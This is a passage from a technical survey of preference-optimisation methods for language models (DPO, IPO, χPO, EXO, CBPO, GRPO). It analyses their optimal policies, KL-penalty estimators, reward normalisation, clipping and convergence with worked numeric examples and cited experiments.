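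Pal and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO can make preferred answers less likely, as cited by Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025) in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) shows that the loss lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones, although the paper leaves experiments to future work. The loss depends on log-probabilities, so a given change in probability affects it more when the response is rare. Once the rejected response is the rarer one, lowering its probability reduces the loss more than raising the preferred response's probability by the same amount.

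The probability of a preferred response should sometimes fall. Labellers prefer B to A 73% of the time, yet the tilted distribution lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.238 because C and D are better than B. The problem with DPO is that it can move the probability to responses about which the data provides no evidence.

### Pairs that always go the same way

If everyone prefers the same response in a pair, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward, so the DPO loss keeps falling as $h$ grows. A larger $\beta$ slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Reaching a loss of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by 99 with $\beta = 1$ and by about $10^{20}$ with $\beta = 0.1$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability however strong the KL penalty is.

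Small samples make unanimous preferences common even when opinions differ. If 80% of people prefer a response, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time. With a single judgement per pair, the recorded preference is always unanimous.

A reward model that fitted such data perfectly would also need infinite rewards, so the problem isn't unique to DPO. But Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models underfit the data in practice, which keeps the rewards finite and the KL penalty effective. DPO has no separate reward model to prevent the problem this way, though developers can still stop training early.

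Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with a response's average win rate against responses from the data. This lies between 0 and 1, so the optimum stays finite. The loss for a pair is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

For a prompt with two responses that are equally common in the data, IPO's target with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the reference odds by 148 if the preference is unanimous and by 10 if it is 73%. For the 73% preference, the tilted distribution for the Bradley-Terry reward would multiply them by 22,000. IPO therefore avoids infinite log-ratios by using a different target. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports a synthetic bandit experiment in which DPO was prone to this overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

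IPO doesn't solve the problem of missing responses, because its guarantee of a unique optimum assumes that the data cover every response the reference model can produce. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but not how far either probability is from its value under the reference model.

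*iREPO* (2024) keeps the Bradley-Terry reward but estimates how strong each preference is. Its loss fits the difference in implicit rewards to the log-odds of the observed preference, so an 80% preference has a target of 1.39 instead of infinity. This requires several judgements per pair, which can come from language models. Unanimous pairs still need special treatment.

### Does DPO minimise the wrong divergence?

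Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argue that DPO minimises the forward KL to $\pi^*$, while RLHF minimises the reverse KL. They propose efficient exact optimisation (EXO) to follow the RLHF direction without reinforcement learning. EXO samples $K$ responses from the reference model and defines two distributions over them:

$$p_\pi(i) \propto \frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}, \qquad p_r(i) \propto e^{r(y_i)/\beta}$$

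It then minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_r)$. As $K$ grows without limit, the gradient approaches that of the reverse KL between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. A generalised version of DPO minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_r \,\|\, p_\pi)$ instead, and its gradient approaches that of the forward KL.

At $\pi^*$, $p_\pi$ and $p_r$ are equal on every set of samples, so both losses are zero for any $K$. They therefore avoid the small-batch bias of weighted fine-tuning. The result about the direction applies to many responses per prompt with graded labels from a reward model, but ordinary DPO uses two responses and a hard label.

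Ji and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the model's summaries with the preferred ones in the dataset.

| Method | Training signal | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | 30.5% |
| EXO | Preference pairs | 55.0% |
| Generalised DPO | Reward model | 41.0% |
| PPO | Reward model | 52.0% |
| EXO | Reward model | 64.0% |
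| Best of 128 samples, no training | Reward model | 60.0% |

In the comparison on preference pairs, EXO differs from DPO in its labels as well as its objective. EXO replaces the labels 1 and 0 with $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to avoid an infinite divergence. This also gives every pair a finite optimum, which DPO lacks, so some of the gain may come from the softer labels. The comparison that uses a reward model better isolates the effect of the objective because both methods use the same graded labels.

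Even there, the explanation is uncertain. The direction of the KL matters at the optimum only if the network can't represent $\pi^*$. Ji and colleagues cite a proof that autoregressive models can't represent every energy-based distribution, but this doesn't show that the models in their experiments couldn't represent $\pi^*$. DPO also did much worse than PPO in these experiments, whereas Rafailov and colleagues reported that it matched or improved on existing methods at summarisation. Ji and colleagues gave DPO and EXO the same hyperparameters in these runs, which may have suited EXO better.

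### Coverage and caution

Theorists measure coverage with a concentrability coefficient, which describes how much more often a policy produces a response than that response appears in the data. A guarantee based on single-policy concentrability requires the data to cover only the policy one hopes to match. All-policy concentrability requires the data to cover every policy the method might produce, which is infeasible for language. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, note that DPO's guarantees need all-policy concentrability.

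*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) traces the problem to the KL penalty, which it shows is too weak to prevent overfitting. Suppose the reference model produces a response once in a million samples, and a new policy produces it half the time. The KL divergence is only 6.2 nats, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.62 units of reward. But 10,000 samples from the reference model have only a 1% chance of containing this response, so its estimated reward is mostly a guess.

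The chi-squared divergence reacts much more strongly:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2\right] - 1$$

In this case, it is about 250,000. Keeping $\chi^2$ small also limits the damage from a wrong reward, because the average reward error under $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ times the root-mean-square error under the reference model, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Ignoring the normalising constant, a reward of $10\beta$ then makes a response about 8 times as likely as under the reference model, compared with 22,000 times under the KL penalty alone.

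χPO's guarantee needs only single-policy concentrability. It concerns the true reward of the trained policy and not its distance from $\pi^*$, which is no longer the target. Like IPO, χPO improves on DPO partly by giving up the tilted distribution.

Barla and colleagues get a similar guarantee for small problems with a separate probability for every response. Their method, PEPO, trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses on which they agree. Cen and colleagues instead add a likelihood term for responses from a chosen distribution. If that distribution is the reference model and the term is very small, the example with comparisons of C and D has a single solution. A and B keep their reference probabilities, while C and D share the remaining 20%. $J$ is then 0.77, slightly above the reference model's 0.75 but well below the maximum of 1.23, because the data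 lack the other comparisons.

### Collecting new comparisons

Online DPO repeatedly samples pairs from the current policy and has people or another model judge them. If probability has moved to a bad response, that response soon appears in a comparison, and training can lower its probability. DPO's target doesn't depend on where the responses come from, so the new samples don't change it as long as the loss keeps the original reference model. Replacing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the newest policy each round would tilt the target further toward high reward each time, as in repeated reward-weighted regression.

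For IPO, the source of the sampled responses does matter, because the reward is a win rate against them. If they come from the current policy, the reward changes as the policy improves. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes online IPO as equivalent to Nash-MD, a method for finding an equilibrium between competing policies.

Online DPO still learns little about good responses that the policy rarely produces. Cen and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of their extra term so that it favours policies whose implicit rewards would give a high value of $J$. For rewards that are linear in known features, they prove that the total shortfall in $J$ over $T$ rounds grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$. By the objective-gap identity, the average divergence from $\pi^*$ then falls roughly like $1/\sqrt{T}$. However, the bound contains the factor $e^{2C + C/\beta}$,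 where $C$ limits the size of the reward parameters. With $C = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 160,000, so the bound gives little indication of how many rounds are needed in practice.

### Fitting the reward by least squares

When developers have numerical rewards, they can fit the rearranged formula directly. Dividing it by $\beta$ and squaring the error gives

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log Z(x) - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

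where $q$ is the distribution of responses in the training data. The expression inside the square equals $\log(\pi/\pi^*)$, so it is zero for every response when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Including $Z$ fixes the probabilities themselves as well as their ratios. If the data in the four-response example contain only C and D, an exact fit gives them their correct probabilities of 0.323 and 0.293. A and B share the remaining 0.384, but the loss doesn't determine how. DPO trained on the same two responses can give A and B together almost all of the probability or almost none.

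The methods in this family differ mainly in how they handle $Z$ and which model they keep close to:

- REBEL, introduced by Gao and colleagues in 2024, fits differences in reward between two responses, so $Z$ cancels. It measures the change from the previous policy, which means that the tilt accumulates over rounds.
- The objective used to train Kimi k1.5 in 2025 also starts each round from the newest policy. It approximates $\beta \log Z$ with the average reward of the sampled responses, which is too low. In the first round of the four-response example, the average is 0.75 instead of 1.23, and the resulting target probabilities add up to 1.62.
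- FlowRL, also from 2025, uses a trajectory-balance loss from generative flow networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward. A small network learns $\log Z$. FlowRL divides the log-ratio by the length of the response, so the same reward has a larger effect on the total probability of a long response than on that of a short one, and the optimum is not exactly $\pi^*$.

Errors in $Z$ matter less when the responses come from the current policy. The gradient of the squared loss is then twice the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, so descending it moves the policy in the same direction as an exact policy gradient step on $J$. $Z$ acts only as a baseline, so an error in it averages out. With older or external responses, the error remains and distorts the fit.

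### Why old and external data are allowed

An ordinary policy gradient averages over the current policy's responses, so older samples need a correction. The least-squares formula, however, must hold for each response separately, whatever its source. Cheng and colleagues use this property in cross-behavior policy optimisation (CBPO), which uses a single loss to train on external solutions, reference-model responses, and new and old samples from the policy.

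They prove that $\pi^*$ is the only minimiser, for almost every prompt, if $Z$ is exact, the policy class contains $\pi^*$, and the data distribution gives positive probability to every response that $\pi^*$ can produce. The mixture of sources then does not affect the optimum. If coverage is imperfect or the network is limited, the mixture does affect the optimum, and their bound on the loss in the objective grows accordingly.

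A reference distribution can easily give every response positive probability, but a finite dataset sampled from it contains only a few of those responses.

The estimate of $Z$ is another weak point. CBPO computes it once from 24 reference responses per prompt and then keeps it fixed. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0 and CBPO's $\beta = 0.2$. With 79% probability, none of the 24 responses is correct, and the estimate of $Z$ is 1 instead of 2.47. Every target probability is then 2.47 times too high.

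Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems and measured average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on external solutions | 36.82% |
| DPO on external solutions | 37.03% |
| CBPO on external solutions and reference responses | 38.30% |
| Fine-tuning, then DAPO (a variant of GRPO) | 42.24% |
| CBPO on the same correct solutions and new samples | 42.37% |
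| CBPO on all sources, including old samples | 44.57% |

With nearly the same data, CBPO and the two-stage method score almost the same. Most of the gain comes from incorrect solutions, reference responses and old samples, which the two-stage method doesn't use. CBPO also did better than PPO with a learned reward model, the setting closest to RLHF. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, was 6.91, compared with 6.35 for PPO.

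The reported precision is a reason for some caution. On one benchmark of 30 problems with 32 attempts each, the standard deviation over five training runs is 0.06 points, equivalent to less than one correct answer out of 960. Random sampling alone should cause a standard deviation of about three answers or more.

Two further experiments show how far training was from the ideal conditions. When Cheng and colleagues increased the number of responses used to estimate $Z$ from 8 to 32, with the training data unchanged, accuracy rose from 42.36% to 45.27%. $Z$ is part of the target in CBPO, whereas in VAR it only weights each prompt. Raising the share of incorrect external solutions from one third to two thirds lowered accuracy from 44.56% to 43.19%, although this share would make no difference under the conditions of the consistency result.

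## Do PPO and GRPO follow the gradient of the stated objective?

PPO with the log-ratio in the reward follows the gradient of $J$, apart from errors from reused samples, clipping and the value function. GRPO as published does not, because it differentiates an estimate of the KL divergence whose gradient is that of a different penalty, and it rescales the rewards for each prompt. Even with unlimited samples and a policy that can represent any distribution, GRPO would converge to something other than the tilted distribution.

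### The gradient of J

For one prompt, $J$ is a sum over responses of $\pi(y)\,[r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))]$. The policy appears both in the probability outside the bracket and in the logarithm inside it. Differentiating the logarithm gives $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla \log \pi]$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. What remains is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\Big(r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - b\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big]$$

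for any constant baseline $b$. At the tilted distribution, $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $\beta\log Z$ for every response, so the gradient vanishes there.

InstructGPT's training follows this formula because it treats the penalised reward as a constant when differentiating. GRPO instead adds an estimate of the divergence to the loss and computes its gradient by automatic differentiation.

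### Three estimators of the same divergence

Write $L = \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ for a response sampled from the policy. Three estimators of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which John Schulman described in a blog post, are in common use:

$$k_1 = L, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12 L^2, \qquad k_3 = L + \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1$$

The average of $k_1$ is the divergence by definition. The ratio in $k_3$ averages one under the policy, so the extra terms cancel on average, but they reduce the noise and keep the estimate from going negative. For the uniform policy in the four-response example, $k_1$ and $k_3$ both average 0.311, the true divergence, with standard deviations of 0.86 for $k_1$ and 0.31 for $k_3$. $k_2$ is biased, with an average of 0.42.

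Of the three estimators, $k_3$ gives the best estimate of the divergence's value here. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the ranking changes when one differentiates the estimators. The divergence depends on the policy through both the sampled responses and the formula, but automatic differentiation differentiates only the formula. If the samples come from the current policy, the average gradients are as follows.

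| Estimator in the loss | Gradient for one sample | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | ∇ log π | Zero |
| k2 | L ∇ log π | Gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended |
| k3 | (1 − π_ref/π) ∇ log π | Gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) |

Of the three KL estimators, only the biased one, $k_2$, has the right gradient when used in the loss. With $k_1$, the penalty only adds noise, whatever the value of $\beta$. With $k_3$, the gradient is that of a KL penalty with its arguments in the wrong order. Tang and Munos call this effect incidental because it comes entirely from the terms added to $k_1$ to reduce noise. Multiplying those terms by a constant scales the strength of the penalty by the same constant, even though the KL estimate stays unbiased.

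### Where the reversed penalty leads

Maximising $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ also has an exact solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability equal to a common constant $\lambda$ gives

$$\pi_{\text{rev}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. In the four-response example with $\beta = 1$, $\lambda$ is 3.09 and the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.162, 0.144, 0.138 and 0.557. The tilted distribution gives 0.146, 0.238, 0.323 and 0.293. The reversed penalty nearly doubles the probability of the best response and cuts that of the second best by more than half. $J$ is 1.047, compared with the maximum of 1.232.

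With a smaller $\beta$ of 0.1, the tilted distribution produces A, the worst response, about once in a trillion samples. The solution for the reversed penalty still produces A 1.7% of the time, because under that penalty A's probability shrinks only in proportion to $\beta$.

The reversed penalty is also weak against the failure that the KL penalty is meant to prevent. Suppose a policy writes one meaningless string half the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model, which would write that string with probability $10^{-20}$. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is about 22 nats, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ is only 0.69, and it would stay at 0.69 if the string were even rarer. Because the coefficient $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ never exceeds one, the penalty pushes back hardly more on a response that has become a million times more likely than on one that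 has become ten times more likely.

Tang and Munos confirmed the prediction in simulations with 100 possible responses. Updates with the intended gradient brought the policy closer to the tilted distribution, and closer still with more samples per step. Updates with $k_3$ in the loss approached $\pi_{\text{rev}}$ instead.

### One token at a time

Implementations usually apply the estimators to each token and add up the results. This introduces a further error, because an early token affects how much divergence the later ones will incur. For token $y_t$, the correct coefficient in $\nabla J$ is

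$$r(y) - b - \beta\sum_{s\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(y_s\mid y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid y_{<s})}$$

The gradient term for $y_t$ can omit earlier log-ratios because the choice of $y_t$ can't change them. Differentiating only each token's own penalty term also omits the later log-ratios, which $y_t$ can affect.

In the two-token version of the example, A and D begin with "Yes", and B and C begin with "No". After "Yes", tilting the distribution raises D from 9% to 67%, a KL divergence of 1.00 nats. After "No", the KL divergence is only 0.12 nats. If training leaves out this later KL when it scores the first token, the policy starts with "Yes" 65% of the time instead of 44%.

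Setting the average update to zero at each token gives the end points below, all with $\beta = 1$.

| Penalty as implemented | A | B | C | D | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, whole response | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.232 |
| k2 in the loss, token by token | 0.217 | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.435 | 1.140 |
| k3 in the loss, token by token | 0.195 | 0.139 | 0.190 | 0.476 | 1.120 |
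| k3 in the loss, whole response | 0.162 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.557 | 1.047 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.004 |

GRPO uses the version in the third row. Its penalty compares next-token distributions in the order $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ but averages over text sampled from the policy. Tang and Munos point out that the penalty's gradient is therefore not the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ over whole responses either. The end point of training now depends on how the tokeniser splits the text, whereas the tilted distribution does not.

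### Does the wrong gradient matter in practice?

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 mathematics problems with $\beta = 0.001$. Training with the intended gradient and training with $k_3$ in the loss gave similar curves of reward against divergence. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference model for the two directions of the KL to be nearly equal, as they are for small changes.

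The choice mattered more when the two models started far apart. A second experiment trained the 8-billion-parameter model only to move closer to a 70-billion-parameter reference. Token-level training with the intended gradient steadily reduced $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, while training with $k_3$ reduced it little. Including the later tokens sped up training further.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both positions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1.

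| Configuration | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | As intended | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Wrong | Stable |

Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse with $k_3$ in the reward to high bias and variance. The form of the bias suggests a more specific reason. For whole responses, the average gradient is that of the penalty

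$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

Close to the reference model, the two terms almost cancel, so they do little to keep the policy there. Further away, the second term grows without bound as the policy's probability of a response that the reference model produces approaches zero. The objective therefore has no maximum, and training rewards the policy for losing variety.

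Of the two stable configurations, $k_1$ in the reward performed better than $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's relative accuracy gains averaged 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on university science questions outside the training data. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. In another Qwen experiment, putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the intended gradient, also performed better than $k_3$ in the loss.

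These results don't show that bias in the gradient caused the difference. The two penalties need not be equally strong at the same $\beta$, and accuracy in these experiments generally fell as $\beta$ rose. If $k_3$ in the loss restrains the policy more, that alone would lower its accuracy. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing rewards at equal divergence, and found hardly any gap. Accuracy also differs from $J$, so neither experiment measures the distance from the tilted distribution.

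Contrary to what the theory suggests, Zhang and Ba (2026) argue in *EMA Policy Gradient* that training for reasoning should use a token-level penalty in the loss, because responses are long and the rewards are reliable. On questions that require a search engine, training with WARP, which uses a whole-response penalty, gave 10.6% accuracy, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. But WARP and GRPO also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

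Zhang and Ba also use a slowly updated average of the policy as the reference, so their training has no fixed tilted distribution to reach. In their runs, a $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ penalty scored 42.3%, against 36.4% for the usual penalty. It kept this advantage until they added a term that spreads probability over more tokens. A developer who cares about benchmark scores may have reason to prefer a gradient other than that of $J$.

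### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, which is harmless, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. For rewards of 0 and 1, let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so in a large group the average gradient of the reward part is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

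Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the objective rather than just rescaling it. GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the success rate $p$. Both increase with $p$, so for a single prompt and no penalty, the same policy maximises both.

With a penalty, they don't, because dividing by the reward's standard deviation multiplies the reward gradient by 2 when the success rate $p$ is 50% and by about 10 when it is 1% or 99%, but doesn't change the penalty. The effective penalty coefficient on a prompt is therefore $\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is smaller on very hard or very easy prompts than on those of medium difficulty, and it changes as the policy improves.

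In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), Vojnovic and Yun study the policies at which GRPO's reward and penalty balance. They conclude that GRPO combines the reward with the reference model in a fundamentally different way from RLHF's exponential tilt. For example, when a group contains two responses with different rewards, GRPO normalises the rewards to 1 and −1, so the size of the difference has no effect.

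For rewards of 0 and 1 and large groups, the balance has a simple form. If the reference model's success rate is $p_0$ and we treat each response as a single action, the average update is zero when

$$p - p_0 = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\beta}$$

The table compares the resulting success rates for $\beta = 0.2$, the value from Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

| Reward and penalty | Reference model succeeds 10% of the time | Reference model succeeds 0.1% of the time |
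|---|---|---|
| As in J | 94% | 13% |
| Plain reward, penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 82% | 80% |
| Normalised reward, penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 100% | 100% |
| Normalised reward, penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π), as in GRPO | 97% | 96% |

When GRPO's updates balance, the policy's success rate hardly depends on the reference model's success rate $p_0$, unlike under $J$. For small $p_0$, the policy's rate is about $1/(1+\beta^2)$. Developers who only want correct answers may well prefer this, but $\beta$ no longer weights divergence against reward as the objective specifies.

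Real groups are too small to follow this formula on hard prompts. With a success rate of 0.1%, 94% of groups of 64 contain no correct answer, so all their rewards are equal and the reward gradient is zero. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that the share of prompts with zero gradient differs between tasks. When a model is trained on several tasks, those that more often produce groups with both correct and incorrect answers therefore dominate the updates, even if the developer has given other tasks more weight. This amounts to changing the prompt distribution $D$ in $J$, which affects the result whenever one network serves all the prompts.

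Putting $k_1$ back into the reward is the obvious repair, but it causes a problem when the reward is divided by its standard deviation. Near the tilted distribution, $r - \beta L$ is almost the same for every response, so its standard deviation approaches zero. Dividing by it scales the small remaining differences up to a standard size, so the updates don't shrink as the policy gets close. Yao and colleagues report that training with this configuration collapsed on all three Qwen models they trained. They attribute the collapse to the distorted objective, and the vanishing standard deviation may also have contributed. Shah and colleagues' stable runs with $k_1$ in the reward used a baseline but didn't divide by the standard deviation.

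Yao and colleagues instead normalise the original rewards, then subtract a penalty that includes the log-ratios of later tokens. This follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is still not $J$. On AIME 2024, their method gave a 30-billion-parameter model a 63.9% chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, compared with 51.3% for the usual penalty in the loss. With a 4-billion-parameter model, their method did worse than the usual penalty, at 41.1% compared with 46.5%.

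### Dividing by length

The original GRPO loss also averages over the tokens of each response, which divides each token's update by the response's length. The gradient of $J$ has no such factor. As a result, a correct answer of 100 tokens gets four times as much weight per token as a correct answer of 400 tokens, and a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one.

Dividing by length also makes the choice of baseline matter. At the tilted distribution of the four-response example, the reward minus the penalty is 1.232 for every response, while the average reward is 1.763. With the average reward as baseline, every response has a coefficient of −0.531. Equal coefficients cancel on average, but dividing by length makes them unequal. The update then pushes short responses down more than long ones, even if the penalty has the intended gradient. The variant Dr. GRPO drops the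 divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Shah and colleagues instead divide by the total number of tokens in the batch, which gives every token the same weight.

### Leaving the penalty out

Some recipes set $\beta$ to zero, which avoids all questions about the penalty's gradient. Shah and colleagues found that this worked best when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs. They also note that Prime-RL, an open training library, seems to have removed its KL loss. Zhang and Ba, by contrast, needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's parameters.

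However, a KL penalty does not guarantee stability. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports sudden drops in accuracy late in GRPO training, both with and without a KL penalty.

### Does clipping flatten the differences in reward?

PPO and GRPO usually take several gradient steps on each batch of responses. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that generated the batch. For a token with advantage $A$ (how much better than expected the outcome was), both algorithms maximise

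$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Clipping sets the gradient to zero if the advantage is positive and $\rho$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, or if the advantage is negative and $\rho$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$. On the first step $\rho$ is one, so clipping has no effect.

Du and colleagues, who proposed VAR, claim that clipping makes the policy distinguish less between responses with similar rewards. For example, they say two responses with rewards of 100 and 99 end up with nearly equal probabilities. They assume that PPO bounds the ratio of the policy to the reference model, but the PPO formula they give has $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in the denominator instead, which undermines their claim.

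Suppose the two responses start with a probability of 0.5 each, $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and clipping applies to whole responses. The tilted distribution gives the better response a probability of 0.731. In the first round, its probability can rise to 0.6 before clipping removes the gradient. PPO then samples from the new policy and measures the ratio from there, so the limit applies to each round separately, and the probability can reach 0.72 in the second round and the target in the third.

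The actual limit is looser still, because PPO clips each token separately. If every token of a 100-token response became 1.2 times as likely, the whole response would become about 80 million times as likely in a single round.

Du and colleagues' criticism does apply to a method that trains on fixed data and always measures the ratio from the reference model, which is how they describe A-LoL, an earlier offline method. In the same example, such a method's gradient would become zero at 0.6 and stay there.

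Clipping can still affect where a finite run of PPO ends. In one round, a token with a probability of 0.001 can rise to only 0.0012 before its gradient disappears, so it would need about 35 rounds to reach 0.5, even if its reward is high. But a policy whose average update is zero also remains unchanged with clipping, since fresh samples always start with $\rho = 1$.

### Samples from an older policy

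The gradients in the table of estimators hold only if the current policy generated the responses. Large training systems often generate text and update the model at the same time, so the samples can be several updates old. The average gradient of $k_1$ in the loss is then no longer zero, and minimising $k_1$ lowers the probability of the responses that the older policy generated.

Importance weights can correct for samples drawn from an older policy, but the correct weight for a whole response is the product of its token weights. If the current policy makes each token of a 500-token response 2% more likely, the weight is about 20,000. Implementations therefore tend to weight each token separately, which ignores the change in the probability of the preceding text. The usual GRPO loss applies no importance weight to the KL penalty. Yao and colleagues note that moving the penalty into the advantage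 at least gives it the same token-level correction as the reward.

Shah and colleagues tested the four configurations on an arithmetic game with samples up to 20 updates old, a setting in which none of them has the intended gradient. Putting $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss still kept training stable, while training without a penalty was unstable. The penalty helped by restraining the updates, whether or not it moved the policy towards the tilted distribution.

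Tang and Munos describe the squared log-ratio, which is $k_2$ up to a constant, as the only penalty that leaves the optimal policy unchanged when another policy supplies the responses. They suggest it for developers who want to train on old samples and keep the original optimum. The least-squares methods related to DPO rely on the same property, as long as the loss treats each response as a whole.

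## How close does training come to the optimum before it stops?

A training run with the correct gradient can still end far from the tilted distribution $\pi^*$. The gradient on a response shrinks as the policy becomes less likely to produce it, so progress can stall, and every run eventually runs out of budget. Measuring the remaining distance requires the partition function, so most evidence about real runs is indirect. This evidence suggests that PPO without a penalty ends further from any tilted distribution than picking the best of several samples does.

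### A correct gradient can be very small

$J$ is concave in the response probabilities, because expected reward is linear in them and the KL divergence is convex. $J$ therefore has a single peak. But training changes a network's parameters, and $J$ is not concave in those.

Take a prompt with two responses, where B has reward 1, a reference probability of 0.1 and its own logit $z$, while A has reward 0. If the policy gives B with probability $p$, then

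$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\left[1 - \beta \log \frac{p/(1-p)}{0.1/0.9}\right]$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the slope at the reference model is 0.09. If $p$ had fallen to one in a million, $J$ would be 0.78 below its maximum, but the slope would be only 0.000002. The penalty favors raising $p$ again and roughly doubles the bracket, but the bracket is multiplied by $p$, so the effect is negligible.

Training never enters that region here, because raising the reward also raises B's probability. With more responses, it can.

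### The best response can become rare while reward rises

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to see a best response. With a single prompt, this is one over the probability of a best response. Their example has one prompt and a number $\varepsilon$ of at most 1/64.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability |
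|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Second best | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε bad responses | 0 | Equal shares of 1/2 |

The reference model needs only six samples on average to produce the best response. Each response has its own logit, and training uses the exact gradient of $J$ with any fixed $\beta$, including zero, so neither interference between responses nor sampling noise can cause a failure.

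At first, both good responses gain probability relative to the bad ones. Each logit's update is multiplied by the response's probability, the effect Sinha and colleagues studied, so the second-best response's logit rises faster because that response is twice as common as the best. Each bad response is so rare that its logit barely falls, and the bad responses lose probability mainly because the second-best response's logit rises. Before long, this also lowers the best response's probability, although expected reward increases throughout.

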